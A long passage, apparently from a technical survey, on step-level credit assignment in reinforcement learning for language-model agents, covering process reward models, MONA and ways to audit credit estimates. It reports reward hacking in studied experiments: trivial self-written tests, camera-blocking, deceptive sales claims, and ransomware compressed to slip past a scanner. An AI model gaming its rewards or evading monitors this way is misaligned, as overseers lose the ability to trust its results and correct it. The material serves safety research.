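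Even the mixture collapsed in a run that doubled the weight of the step scores. The model began to write long, repetitive answers that the final check accepted as correct, and its accuracy plunged within five updates. A step scorer could in principle have caught the repetition, but this one's training data contained no such answers.

### DeepSeek's objections and the evidence

DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when it published R1, and gave three main reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, using a learned scorer tends to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek still thought such scorers were good at reranking answers, but not worth the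 extra computation in large-scale training.

The first objection is weaker for agents that use tools, because each tool call provides a natural boundary between steps. But it is often harder to tell whether a tool call was right than to check a line of algebra. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that scorers for agents have to estimate a call's correctness from eventual outcomes.

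Tests by other researchers support the second objection. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step scorers usually failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticize each step. Cheng and colleagues' scorer set a record on a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, with 57.5 points out of 100. A scorer can evidently be accurate enough to speed up training and still make many errors that the model being trained could exploit.

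PURE supports the third objection, and *VeriGate* (2026) also calls it problematic to use step scorers naively as the main reward. The gains from PURE and from Setlur and colleagues' method are evidence on the other side, but the best PURE results used some checked answers, and Setlur and colleagues kept the outcome in the reward.

Two 2026 methods for long-running agents, TRACE and *TRCA*, assign credit to steps without training a scorer. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 96.5% of a small model's early attempts at several long tasks failed. In 85.6% of the groups of attempts, none succeeded, so GRPO would have learned nothing from those groups. Yet human annotators and a language-model judge found that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts gave useful information, such as whether the agent had made progress.

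A language model writes a rubric for each type of task before training starts. The rubric lists evidence to find, operations to complete and invalid actions to avoid. During training, the system checks each action's results against the rubric without calling a judge model. The reward has two parts. The agent earns the first every time an action meets an item, and the second only the first time. If finding an error message is worth 0.1 points, an agent that reads it five times earns 0.5 from the first part and 0.1 from the second, before weighting. The agent keeps both parts even when the attempt fails, so the rubric can change the goal just as hand-written bonuses can.

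With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 6.0% to 12.6% higher than competing methods on the simulated store WebShop. But with a smaller model on ALFWorld's cleaning tasks, it succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 97.6% for Tan and colleagues' hindsight method.

These results support giving agents credit for individual steps, but they don't address DeepSeek's objection to learned scorers, because neither method trains one. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned scorer with program checks on the form of each step's inputs and outputs. An agent can't easily pass these checks with data in the wrong form, but the checks may miss errors of content. For example, a check can confirm that a step returned a list of dates, but not that the dates are correct.

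## Rewarding steps by approval given before the outcome

If the final measure has a flaw, accurate credit assignment rewards every step that helped exploit it. For example, it would reward a software-repair agent for deleting a failing test.

Some alignment researchers propose having an overseer reward each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what it leads to. The eventual outcome does not change that reward.

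### Judging the process

Researchers at Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit, made an early case for this approach. They call a system outcome-based if training adjusts all its parts to raise a final score. In a process-based system, people understand how the system divides up a task, and they supervise the separate pieces of reasoning. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan.

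One example is a review of whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system searches for studies and checks whether each one covers similar people, is a randomized trial and has a low risk of bias. It drops the studies that fail and summarizes the rest. Someone can verify each judgment against a single paper, without waiting to find out whether the supplements worked.

Ought gives two reasons for splitting long tasks into short ones like this. First, outcome data for decade-long forecasts or policy decisions are difficult or impossible to get. Second, a capable system trained on an outcome measure will eventually game it if compromising a sensor is easier than doing the job.

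### Where splitting fails

The pieces need to be independent enough to judge separately, and often they aren't. Suppose three papers in the iron review report the same trial. Every answer about each paper is correct, but the summary counts the trial three times. A check for duplicates would fix this, but only if someone thinks to add it. Like step rewards, judging the pieces separately misses anything that depends on how they combine.

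Splitting a system into steps can also reduce performance. Ought concedes that end-to-end training can almost always improve any one metric. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained end to end replaced earlier structured systems. But once designers tune the search step to improve the final summary, nobody can judge that step by itself any more. Ought hoped that an evaluator inside the system would reject changes that blurred a component's role. One reader replied that operators under pressure to improve outcomes would have little reason to add one.

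### Training on one step at a time

*MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), is a training method that doesn't require splitting a task into self-contained pieces. An overseer, the person or system that supplies the rewards, judges each step in light of the whole task. The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents.

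The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an unwanted strategy earns a high return through two or more steps that are all necessary. For example, a software agent might loosen a test and then write code that passes only the looser version.

At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action that maximizes

r(s_t, a_t) + E[γ r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + … + γ^(H−t) r(s_H, a_H)].

MONA drops the later rewards and puts a forecast in their place:

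r_I(s_t, a_t) + r_A(s_t, a_t).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Training runs as follows:

1. The agent works through the task as usual.
2. The overseer scores each action without using what the action actually led to.
3. The training program cuts the trajectory into single steps and treats each one as a complete task.
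4. Each update uses only that step's own reward and approval.

Process reward models score individual steps, but training usually still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent therefore learns to take steps that both look good and lead to a high final score.

The approval serves a similar purpose to the potential in reward shaping, but it doesn't cancel over a trajectory, so an error in it can change which policy is best. If the overseer wrongly dislikes a good first step, later success won't correct the mistake.

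Farquhar and colleagues prove which parts of the future the agent has reason to influence under each objective. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. In a causal diagram, such an incentive requires a path of arrows from the action, through that thing, to a reward included in the objective.

- In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through all the later situations and rewards, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them.
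- With MONA, the agent has a control incentive over the situation its action immediately produces and over that step's r_I and r_A, but not over any later situation or reward.

When each step is rewarded by approval given before the outcome, the agent can still gain by making an action look more useful than it is, but it no longer gains by making a later reward easier to get.

The theorem covers only what training rewards, so a trained agent might still carry out a multi-step hack. The first step of the hack might happen to look good to the overseer, or the agent might have acquired its own goals from other training. In 2020, Richard Ngo questioned myopic training partly because a model could learn to plan ahead even if training never rewarded planning.

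### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) write ten tests for a short programming problem. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. The first model then wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the solution passed, minus a penalty for long code. They used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation.

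Both training methods used the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the solution also counted toward the step that wrote the tests.

Suppose a thorough set of tests leads to a solution that passes 70% of them, while a trivial set leads to one that passes them all. Both sets are correct, and test quality has a weight of 0.1. Ignoring the terms for format and code length, ordinary training credits the thorough tests with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the trivial ones with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, while MONA credits both with 0.1.

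After about 500 updates, the ordinary agent was reward hacking heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the call to the sorting function also earned it 0.016 points by saving eight characters. Later it wrote solutions that returned a constant. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did much worse on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent sorted the list and kept improving throughout training. The pattern was the same across ten random seeds.

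In this experiment, the approval gave the MONA agent no incentive to write thorough tests either. Its better tests probably came from behavior the model already had, which training on the solution's score would have gradually removed. Preserving this behavior is still useful, but it doesn't show that an overseer can teach good planning.

The researchers also had to create favorable conditions for hacking to appear. They told the model it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it solved the problems too well for training to improve it. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, but the results were inconclusive. The ordinary agents tried ways of colluding to keep prices low, then settled into honest bidding, as the MONA agents did.

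### Blocking the camera

The other experiment allowed longer strategies. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid pushes boxes toward a hole, earning 1 point for each box that goes in and losing 0.01 for every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the blocking box too. Even if this took 40 extra steps, the agent would finish 0.6 points ahead.

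For the approval, Farquhar and colleagues used the value function of the best policy for the intended goal, where a second box loses a point. They then varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps ahead that training takes into account. An agent trained one step at a time didn't learn to block the camera, while agents with longer horizons did.

Adding random errors to the approval made the one-step agent less reliable. A somewhat longer horizon could make up for this without bringing back the hack, even when the errors were large. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

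The safe horizon was longer when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. A designer of a real system won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so the horizon has to be a cautious guess.

The results were similar with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final rates from the released data. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behavior, while MONA ended with 0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that always hacked. It removed the hacking in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch, so MONA does more than prevent agents from discovering the hack.

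These experiments are good tests of what a short horizon does, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could supply the approval, because the experimenters computed it from the intended goal. A designer who could do that for a real task could reward the intended goal directly.

### When approval depends on what happened

Replacing the overseer's forecast with something more accurate, such as the score after a model finishes the task, can bring back multi-step hacking. This happened in another language-model experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a frozen model finished the task. The agent had no incentive to set up its own later actions, but it learned to steer the frozen model toward the shortcut.

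If the approval depends on later situations, the causal diagram has a path from the action through those situations to a reward that the objective counts, so the agent again has an incentive to control them.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
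| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Misses benefits that the overseer can't see |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | The forecasters may foresee a hack and predict a high score without mentioning it |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the score | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
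| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Allows any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

According to *MONA*, the right reward for a step is likely, in many cases, to be the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be when the agent continues from it. *Math-Shepherd*'s labels don't qualify because they come from letting a model finish each solution, which ties them too closely to the outcome. MONA therefore has to avoid the most accurate ways of measuring a step's contribution.

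Heath began testing this range on the camera task by replacing the computed approval with a learned one. One classifier estimates the chance that a step belongs to intended behavior, another estimates the chance that it belongs to a hack, and the approval is the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time.

That is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to hack. Heath makes the same point and adds that most results come from single runs. The best run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. More seriously, the second classifier needs examples that someone has already recognized as hacks, while MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognize them.

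### Move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which top players thought was a blunder but recognized as brilliant after the game. An overseer scoring the move in advance would probably have given it a low score, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

How much an agent loses depends on the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next situation under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In the all-success job, even a coin-flipper's values are enough for the agent to pick B every time and score 1, because B has the higher value at each stage until something fails. The coin-flipper itself averages 0.125.

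In the earlier choice between left and right, if the expert finds the winning option on the right only 10% of the time, the approval is 0.6 for left and 0.1 for right. The agent goes left and succeeds 60% of the time, which beats the expert's 35%. An agent trained on outcomes could learn to succeed every time by going right, but MONA gives the agent no incentive to try this.

Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how much the designer trusts the final measure. The rules of Go define winning perfectly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the measure has flaws, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a discovery or an exploit, and people may be unable to tell which. If a discovery gains 1 point and an exploit loses 20, allowing such strategies is worthwhile on average only if fewer than one in 21 is an exploit.

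MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming experiment, the agent could have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Similarly, a chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and prevent if designers keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable damage.

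### Can foresight be gamed more easily than hindsight?

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend nearly the opposite. They argue that asking people to judge advice before its consequences are known rewards an AI system for making people too optimistic. They propose simulating the consequences and showing them to the evaluator first. The simulation can contain errors, but the system can't gain by distorting it as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the system told the user.

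The test used a shopping chatbot, with a language model playing the shoppers during training. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. In a study with 200 people, a purchase that failed to meet the shopper's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1 depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
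|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Farquhar and colleagues reply that misleading a shopper is a single-step hack, and that feedback based on hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible again. They would keep feedback based on foresight and give the overseer better tools for spotting bad steps.

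In each experiment, the other side's signal was corrupt. The shopping simulation could check the television's real features, which the chatbot couldn't change, so hindsight was reliable. Hindsight was unreliable in the programming experiment because the agent wrote the tests that measured its outcome. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the agent can influence how people measure the outcome. If it can't, showing the evaluator what happened seems clearly better.

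### What the designer has to know

Outcome training and MONA demand different knowledge from a designer.

| | Training on the outcome | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| What must be accurate | The final measure, for every strategy the agent might find | The forecast, for every step the agent might take |
| What the designer needn't know | Why a step helps | What the multi-step hacks would look like |
| What an error does | Reinforces every step of an exploit | Blocks good steps or rewards ones that only look good |
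| Which new strategies the agent can learn | Any that score well | Those whose steps look promising to the overseer |

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on 2025 systems, because people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They recommended better monitoring first. That advice depends on hacks remaining detectable and fixable, so it needs rechecking with each new generation of models.

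They make an exception when a safety property is so important that even rare, disguised violations are unacceptable and the designer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can make the problem worse. In their example, an agent meant to earn money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If ordinary training penalizes the agent for setting off the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the code brings no reward unless the overseer sees some use for it.

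A designer can also apply the idea to only part of a task. In the programming experiment, each "step" was a whole set of tests or a whole solution, and training blocked credit only between the two. An agent that repairs software could likewise train on outcomes for most of its work, while any step that writes or edits tests would receive no credit from the test results.

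## Checking the credit estimates and the trained system

A trained agent can do well even when the credit estimates used to train it are wrong. One hindsight method for language-model agents can rank a routine action above a decisive one, yet agents trained with it succeeded more often. Evaluators therefore have to check the estimates and the agent separately.

### Tasks with a known answer

The quickest way to test a credit estimator is to run it on a task built so that the decisive step is known in advance. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this with small simulated tasks. In one of them, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a third step has no effect. The exact Shapley values for the three steps are 0.455, 0.455 and 0, and the estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

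Tasks with built-in answers also reveal a mistake that is easy to miss on real tasks. Suppose step 2 goes wrong 30% of the time, which makes the run fail, and steps 1 and 3 don't affect the outcome. An experimenter takes a failed run, goes back to one step, chooses again there, and lets the agent continue.

| Step | Success after choosing again | Success after repeating the recorded choice | Difference |
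|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 2 | 70% | 0% | 70 points |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

When reruns are compared with the original failure, step 1 looks as important as step 2, because rerunning from step 1 also gives the agent another try at step 2. Shah handles this by attributing the failure to the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference. In this example, a control that repeats the recorded choice also works, but it needs twice as many runs.

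Larger tests use real agents. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. The earlier Who&When has 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive step, according to *FALAT* (2026). Shah reports that the best language-model judges find that exact step about 14% of the time. Both benchmarks assume one decisive step per run, so they can't test how well a method shares credit among several steps.

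### Comparing cheap scores with reruns

On real tasks, nobody knows how much credit each step deserves, so the next best check is to rerun a sample of steps and see whether the scores that take less compute agree with the results. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) tests scores for coding agents this way, by replacing one step and measuring the effect on the final outcome.

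Credits estimated from reruns need checking too. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) went back to 172 points in ALFWorld runs and tried the recorded action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated everything with new random seeds, for 27,520 runs in total. The two sets of credits had a correlation of 0.74, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.33. Probably a few steps with large effects account for most of the 0.74 correlation, and the order of the remaining steps is largely noise. Rankings within a single trajectory agreed better, with a median correlation of 0.60 where it could be calculated. Since the two sets are equally noisy, even a perfectly accurate credit estimate would have a correlation of only about 0.86, the square root of 0.74, with either of them.

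A score can also seem useful when another part of the procedure produced the improvement. Haiyue Zhang used several scores to choose where to intervene in 30 failed runs, and used the first set of reruns to choose the best alternative action at each point. With two of the scores, success rose by 8.5 percentage points over repeating the original action. But the same procedure at randomly chosen points did almost as well. The scores' lead over random choice was 3.3 points, with a margin of error from −2 to +13.

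*Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question in training. In each run, the researchers updated a customer-service agent once on the same attempts, changing only how they spread the credit over the turns.

| Credit | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Same credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| Concentrated on turns with visible progress | 0.510 |
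| Concentrated on random turns | 0.513 |

The check detected progress only when the agent changed the database, so in 98% of attempts one turn received all the credit, although success took five to eight tool calls. The experiment is too small to show that choosing the right turns is useless, since the true difference between the last two rows could plausibly be several hundredths in either direction. It does show why a method meant to find the important steps should have to outperform a random choice of steps. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a random-credit baseline of this kind.

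### Measuring the noise

A difference in estimated credit between two actions is not evidence that one is better if identical reruns differ by as much. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) sent a language-model server the same requests twice with the same random seeds. The two passes disagreed about whether a token's credit was positive, negative or zero in 9 to 23% of cases, because rounding errors depend on how the server groups its work. Feeding the text back in as a new prompt, as VinePPO does, added another 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement.

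These errors roughly average out, so training on many steps is fairly safe, but picking out individual "critical" tokens is risky. Software that makes the arithmetic independent of the grouping completely removed both kinds of disagreement. All the experiments cost less than $10 in total.

Agents that use tools have an extra problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 situations in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. Restored copies of each situation always behaved like one another. But they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the random-number sequence. Comparing copies only with each other would have missed this, so at least one comparison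 has to be with the original run. (The final scores didn't change in this experiment, so it is unclear how much such errors matter for credit based on outcomes.)

### What reruns cost

Suppose one choice leads to success 50% of the time and the alternative 55%. The number of runs needed for each branch is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.45] / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A trajectory with 50 steps and two branches per step needs 50 × 2 × 1,560 = 156,000 runs. At a minute each, that is 108 days on one machine. If none of the steps matters, testing all 50 at the 5% level will produce two or three false alarms on average. Holding the chance of even one false alarm to 5% raises the total to about 340,000 runs.

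Sixteen runs per action is therefore far too few to judge single steps. In Haiyue Zhang's second set, the margin of error excluded zero for only 3 of the 172.

Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. Telling a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes about 90 runs per branch. Checking a score that takes little compute also requires fewer runs than measuring every step individually, because the results can be pooled. For example, 200 random steps can be split into the half that the score rates highest and the half it rates lowest. With 16 runs per branch at each step, this takes 6,400 runs in total and gives each half 1,600 per branch, about enough to detect an average effect of 5 points.

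### Six questions and a reporting card

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang lists six problems that can undermine a claim about credit and gives a minimum check for each. The last column shows how many of 42 papers on credit assignment for language models proposed a method that responds to the problem.

| Question | Minimum check if the answer is yes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Can the same text lead to different results because of something hidden in the running system? | Restore the hidden state as well as the text | 24 |
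| Does the record leave out anything that affects the result? | Argue that the record is sufficient, or check it against the missing information | 10 |
| Is it hard to repeat the situation exactly? | Say how the reruns restore it, and measure the noise between identical ones | 19 |
| Does the method compare unlike things, such as words and tool calls? | Test each kind separately | 20 |
| Are intermediate steps hard to verify? | Compare the judge or critic with real reruns | 32 |
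| Does one agent's action change what other agents do? | Change one agent's messages or role and see what happens | 7 |

The second question matters most for anyone working from logs, since a hidden factor can leave even the sign of the credit undetermined.

Zhang also proposes a reporting card, on which researchers state exactly what their credit numbers mean. VinePPO's card might look like this:

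| Field | Entry for VinePPO |
|---|---|
| What gets credit, compared with what | One step of a solution, compared with what the model usually does there |
| What situation the comparison starts from | The problem and the text so far |
| Where the comparison comes from | Real reruns, started by feeding the text back in |
| What happens afterwards | The same model finishes, and its final answer decides the score |
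| Number of repetitions and uncertainty | Nine per point, with a standard error of about 0.24 for a step's credit when success is a coin flip |
| How training uses the credit | In place of the critic's estimates in PPO |

Each field on the card is paired with evidence that could count against the claim. For the first field, the researchers should show that their conclusion holds under other reasonable choices of comparison. Filling in a card doesn't improve a bad estimate, and Zhang says that independent authors and reviewers haven't yet tested the format. Even so, a reader of this particular card can see at once that the credits come from reruns whose noise level wasn't measured.

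### What published gains are worth

Zhang's audit of the same 42 papers shows where the evidence is thin.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A matched baseline that gives whole trajectories credit | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit component | 39 |
| The same model, data and computing budget for both methods | 19 |
| The extra cost of the credit method, as a number | 21 |
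| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

So missing baselines are rare, and the usual faults are unequal budgets and unknown uncertainty. (The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.)

Unequal budgets can reverse a result. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, compared ordinary GRPO with a version that adds step credit from reruns. Across their studies they did 1,668 training runs on six small models. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the result depended on what they held equal:

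| Held equal | Accuracy with step credit, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time | −7.8 points |
| Tokens generated | −14.3 points |

The reruns used 91% of the tokens, so the same number of tokens was enough for 584 updates with GRPO but only 50 with step credit. Using one rerun per point instead of four reduced the deficit at equal training time to 2.2 points.

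Credit estimates can pass a check without improving training. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of updates, the part of the update that only step credit can supply pointed in nearly the right direction. Yet training with a small weight on that credit did only about as well as GRPO, and a large weight lowered performance by 12.4 points.

These were short math solutions, at most 768 tokens long. Zhang conjectures that finer credit is more likely to be worth the extra resources on long agent tasks, and Singh and colleagues' results don't contradict that. A fair test would give the baseline the same resources as the credit method. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by giving GRPO more ordinary attempts in place of the credit method's extra runs.

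The other weak point is relying on a single training run. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports three runs of a GRPO variant on a math competition. With one try per problem, the variant beat GRPO by 8.6% to 7.6% in the main run but lost the other two, by 8.3% to 8.4% and 8.2% to 8.7%. With 256 tries per problem, it won all three times, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. The repeat runs therefore support the claimed gain at 256 tries but weaken the evidence for one at a single try. Small test sets can also make comparisons unreliable. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 examples changed when the test grew to 500. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is about 8 points with 36 examples and 2 with 500.

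I would treat a lead of a few points over the baseline as unproven if it comes from one training run or if the new method used more computation.

### Checking the trained agent

Logging the outcome separately is as useful for learned step rewards as for hand-written bonuses, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for training in general. A widening gap between the average step reward and the true success rate on a graph is a warning. Because the two scales differ, it also helps to check whether attempts with a higher step reward succeed more often, and whether that correlation is weakening.

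The training reward can diverge from the true reward quickly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) kept the true reward out of training and used it only for monitoring. Most of the models that earlier fine-tuning had primed for cheating learned to exploit the training reward within 100 steps, and their real performance suffered.

A narrow gap is weaker evidence than a wide one. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that coding models learned to predict what a flawed test would accept before they began exploiting it regularly. The models' answers to direct questions about what the test would accept predicted later cheating while the visible rate of cheating was still low.

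The graph doesn't show what the agent is doing, so someone has to read attempts. Failures with a high step reward show which rewards the agent can collect without completing the task. Successes with a low step reward often use a sound method that the designer didn't think of and that training is now discouraging. The sample should also include a few successes with a high step reward, in case the final check is also wrong. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) warns that a model's reasoning can look plausible even when the model is using a shortcut, so readers should compare what the agent wrote with what it did. If 2% of high-scoring attempts cheat, reading 50 of them gives a 64% chance of seeing at least one case, and reading 150 gives a 95% chance.

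Finally, the agent should be tested on tasks as long as those it will meet in use. Zhang notes that researchers have evaluated credit methods on tasks of 5 to 30 turns, while software-repair agents routinely take 50 to 100 turns or more. Some decline in success is normal as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with every step necessary, will complete 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. If it completes only 10% of the 100-step tasks, it is doing worse on later steps than on early ones, and success rates for each stage, like those in *Temporal GRPO*, will show where.

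### Warning signs and remedies

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted step rewards miss the scores of new trajectories, and more data doesn't help | The goal isn't additive | Add the missing history to the situation, or score whole trajectories |
| Estimates fit the old data but fail on the new policy's trajectories | Poor coverage | Collect outcomes from the new policy, and limit how far it moves between checks |
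| Success falls faster with length than the error rate per step implies | Poor coverage of late situations | Train on longer tasks, or start some attempts near the end |
| Step reward rises while true success stalls or falls | An exploitable proxy | Repair or remove the reward that the agent exploits, and give the outcome more weight |
| Many successes have a low step reward | A proxy that misses valid methods | Reduce its weight, and rerun some of the steps it marked down |
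| Identical reruns or repeated training runs disagree | Noisy credit | Use more runs, and average over steps instead of picking out single ones |
| Credit on random steps works just as well | Noisy credit, or credit on too few steps | Go back to even credit until the method can beat it |

### A checklist for the judge

**The goal and the data**

- Has someone swapped the endings of trajectories to test whether the goal is additive?
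- Do the data include the actions that the new policy takes?

**The credit estimates**

- Does the estimator find a decisive step that someone built in, and split the credit when two steps matter jointly?
- Do the cheap scores agree with real reruns on randomly chosen steps?
- How often do identical reruns disagree, and does a restored situation behave like the original run?
- Does the method beat both even credit and the same credit on random steps?

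**The comparison with other methods**

- Is the reporting card complete?
- Did the baseline get the same model, data, tuning and total computation, counting reruns that the method threw away?
- Are there at least three training runs of each method, and does the lead exceed the variation between them?

**The trained agent**

- Is there a graph of true success next to the step reward? If the true outcome takes months, is a held-out group waiting for it?
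- Has someone read high-reward failures and low-reward successes, and enough of them to catch a rare exploit?
- Has the agent been through tasks of the length it will face in use?
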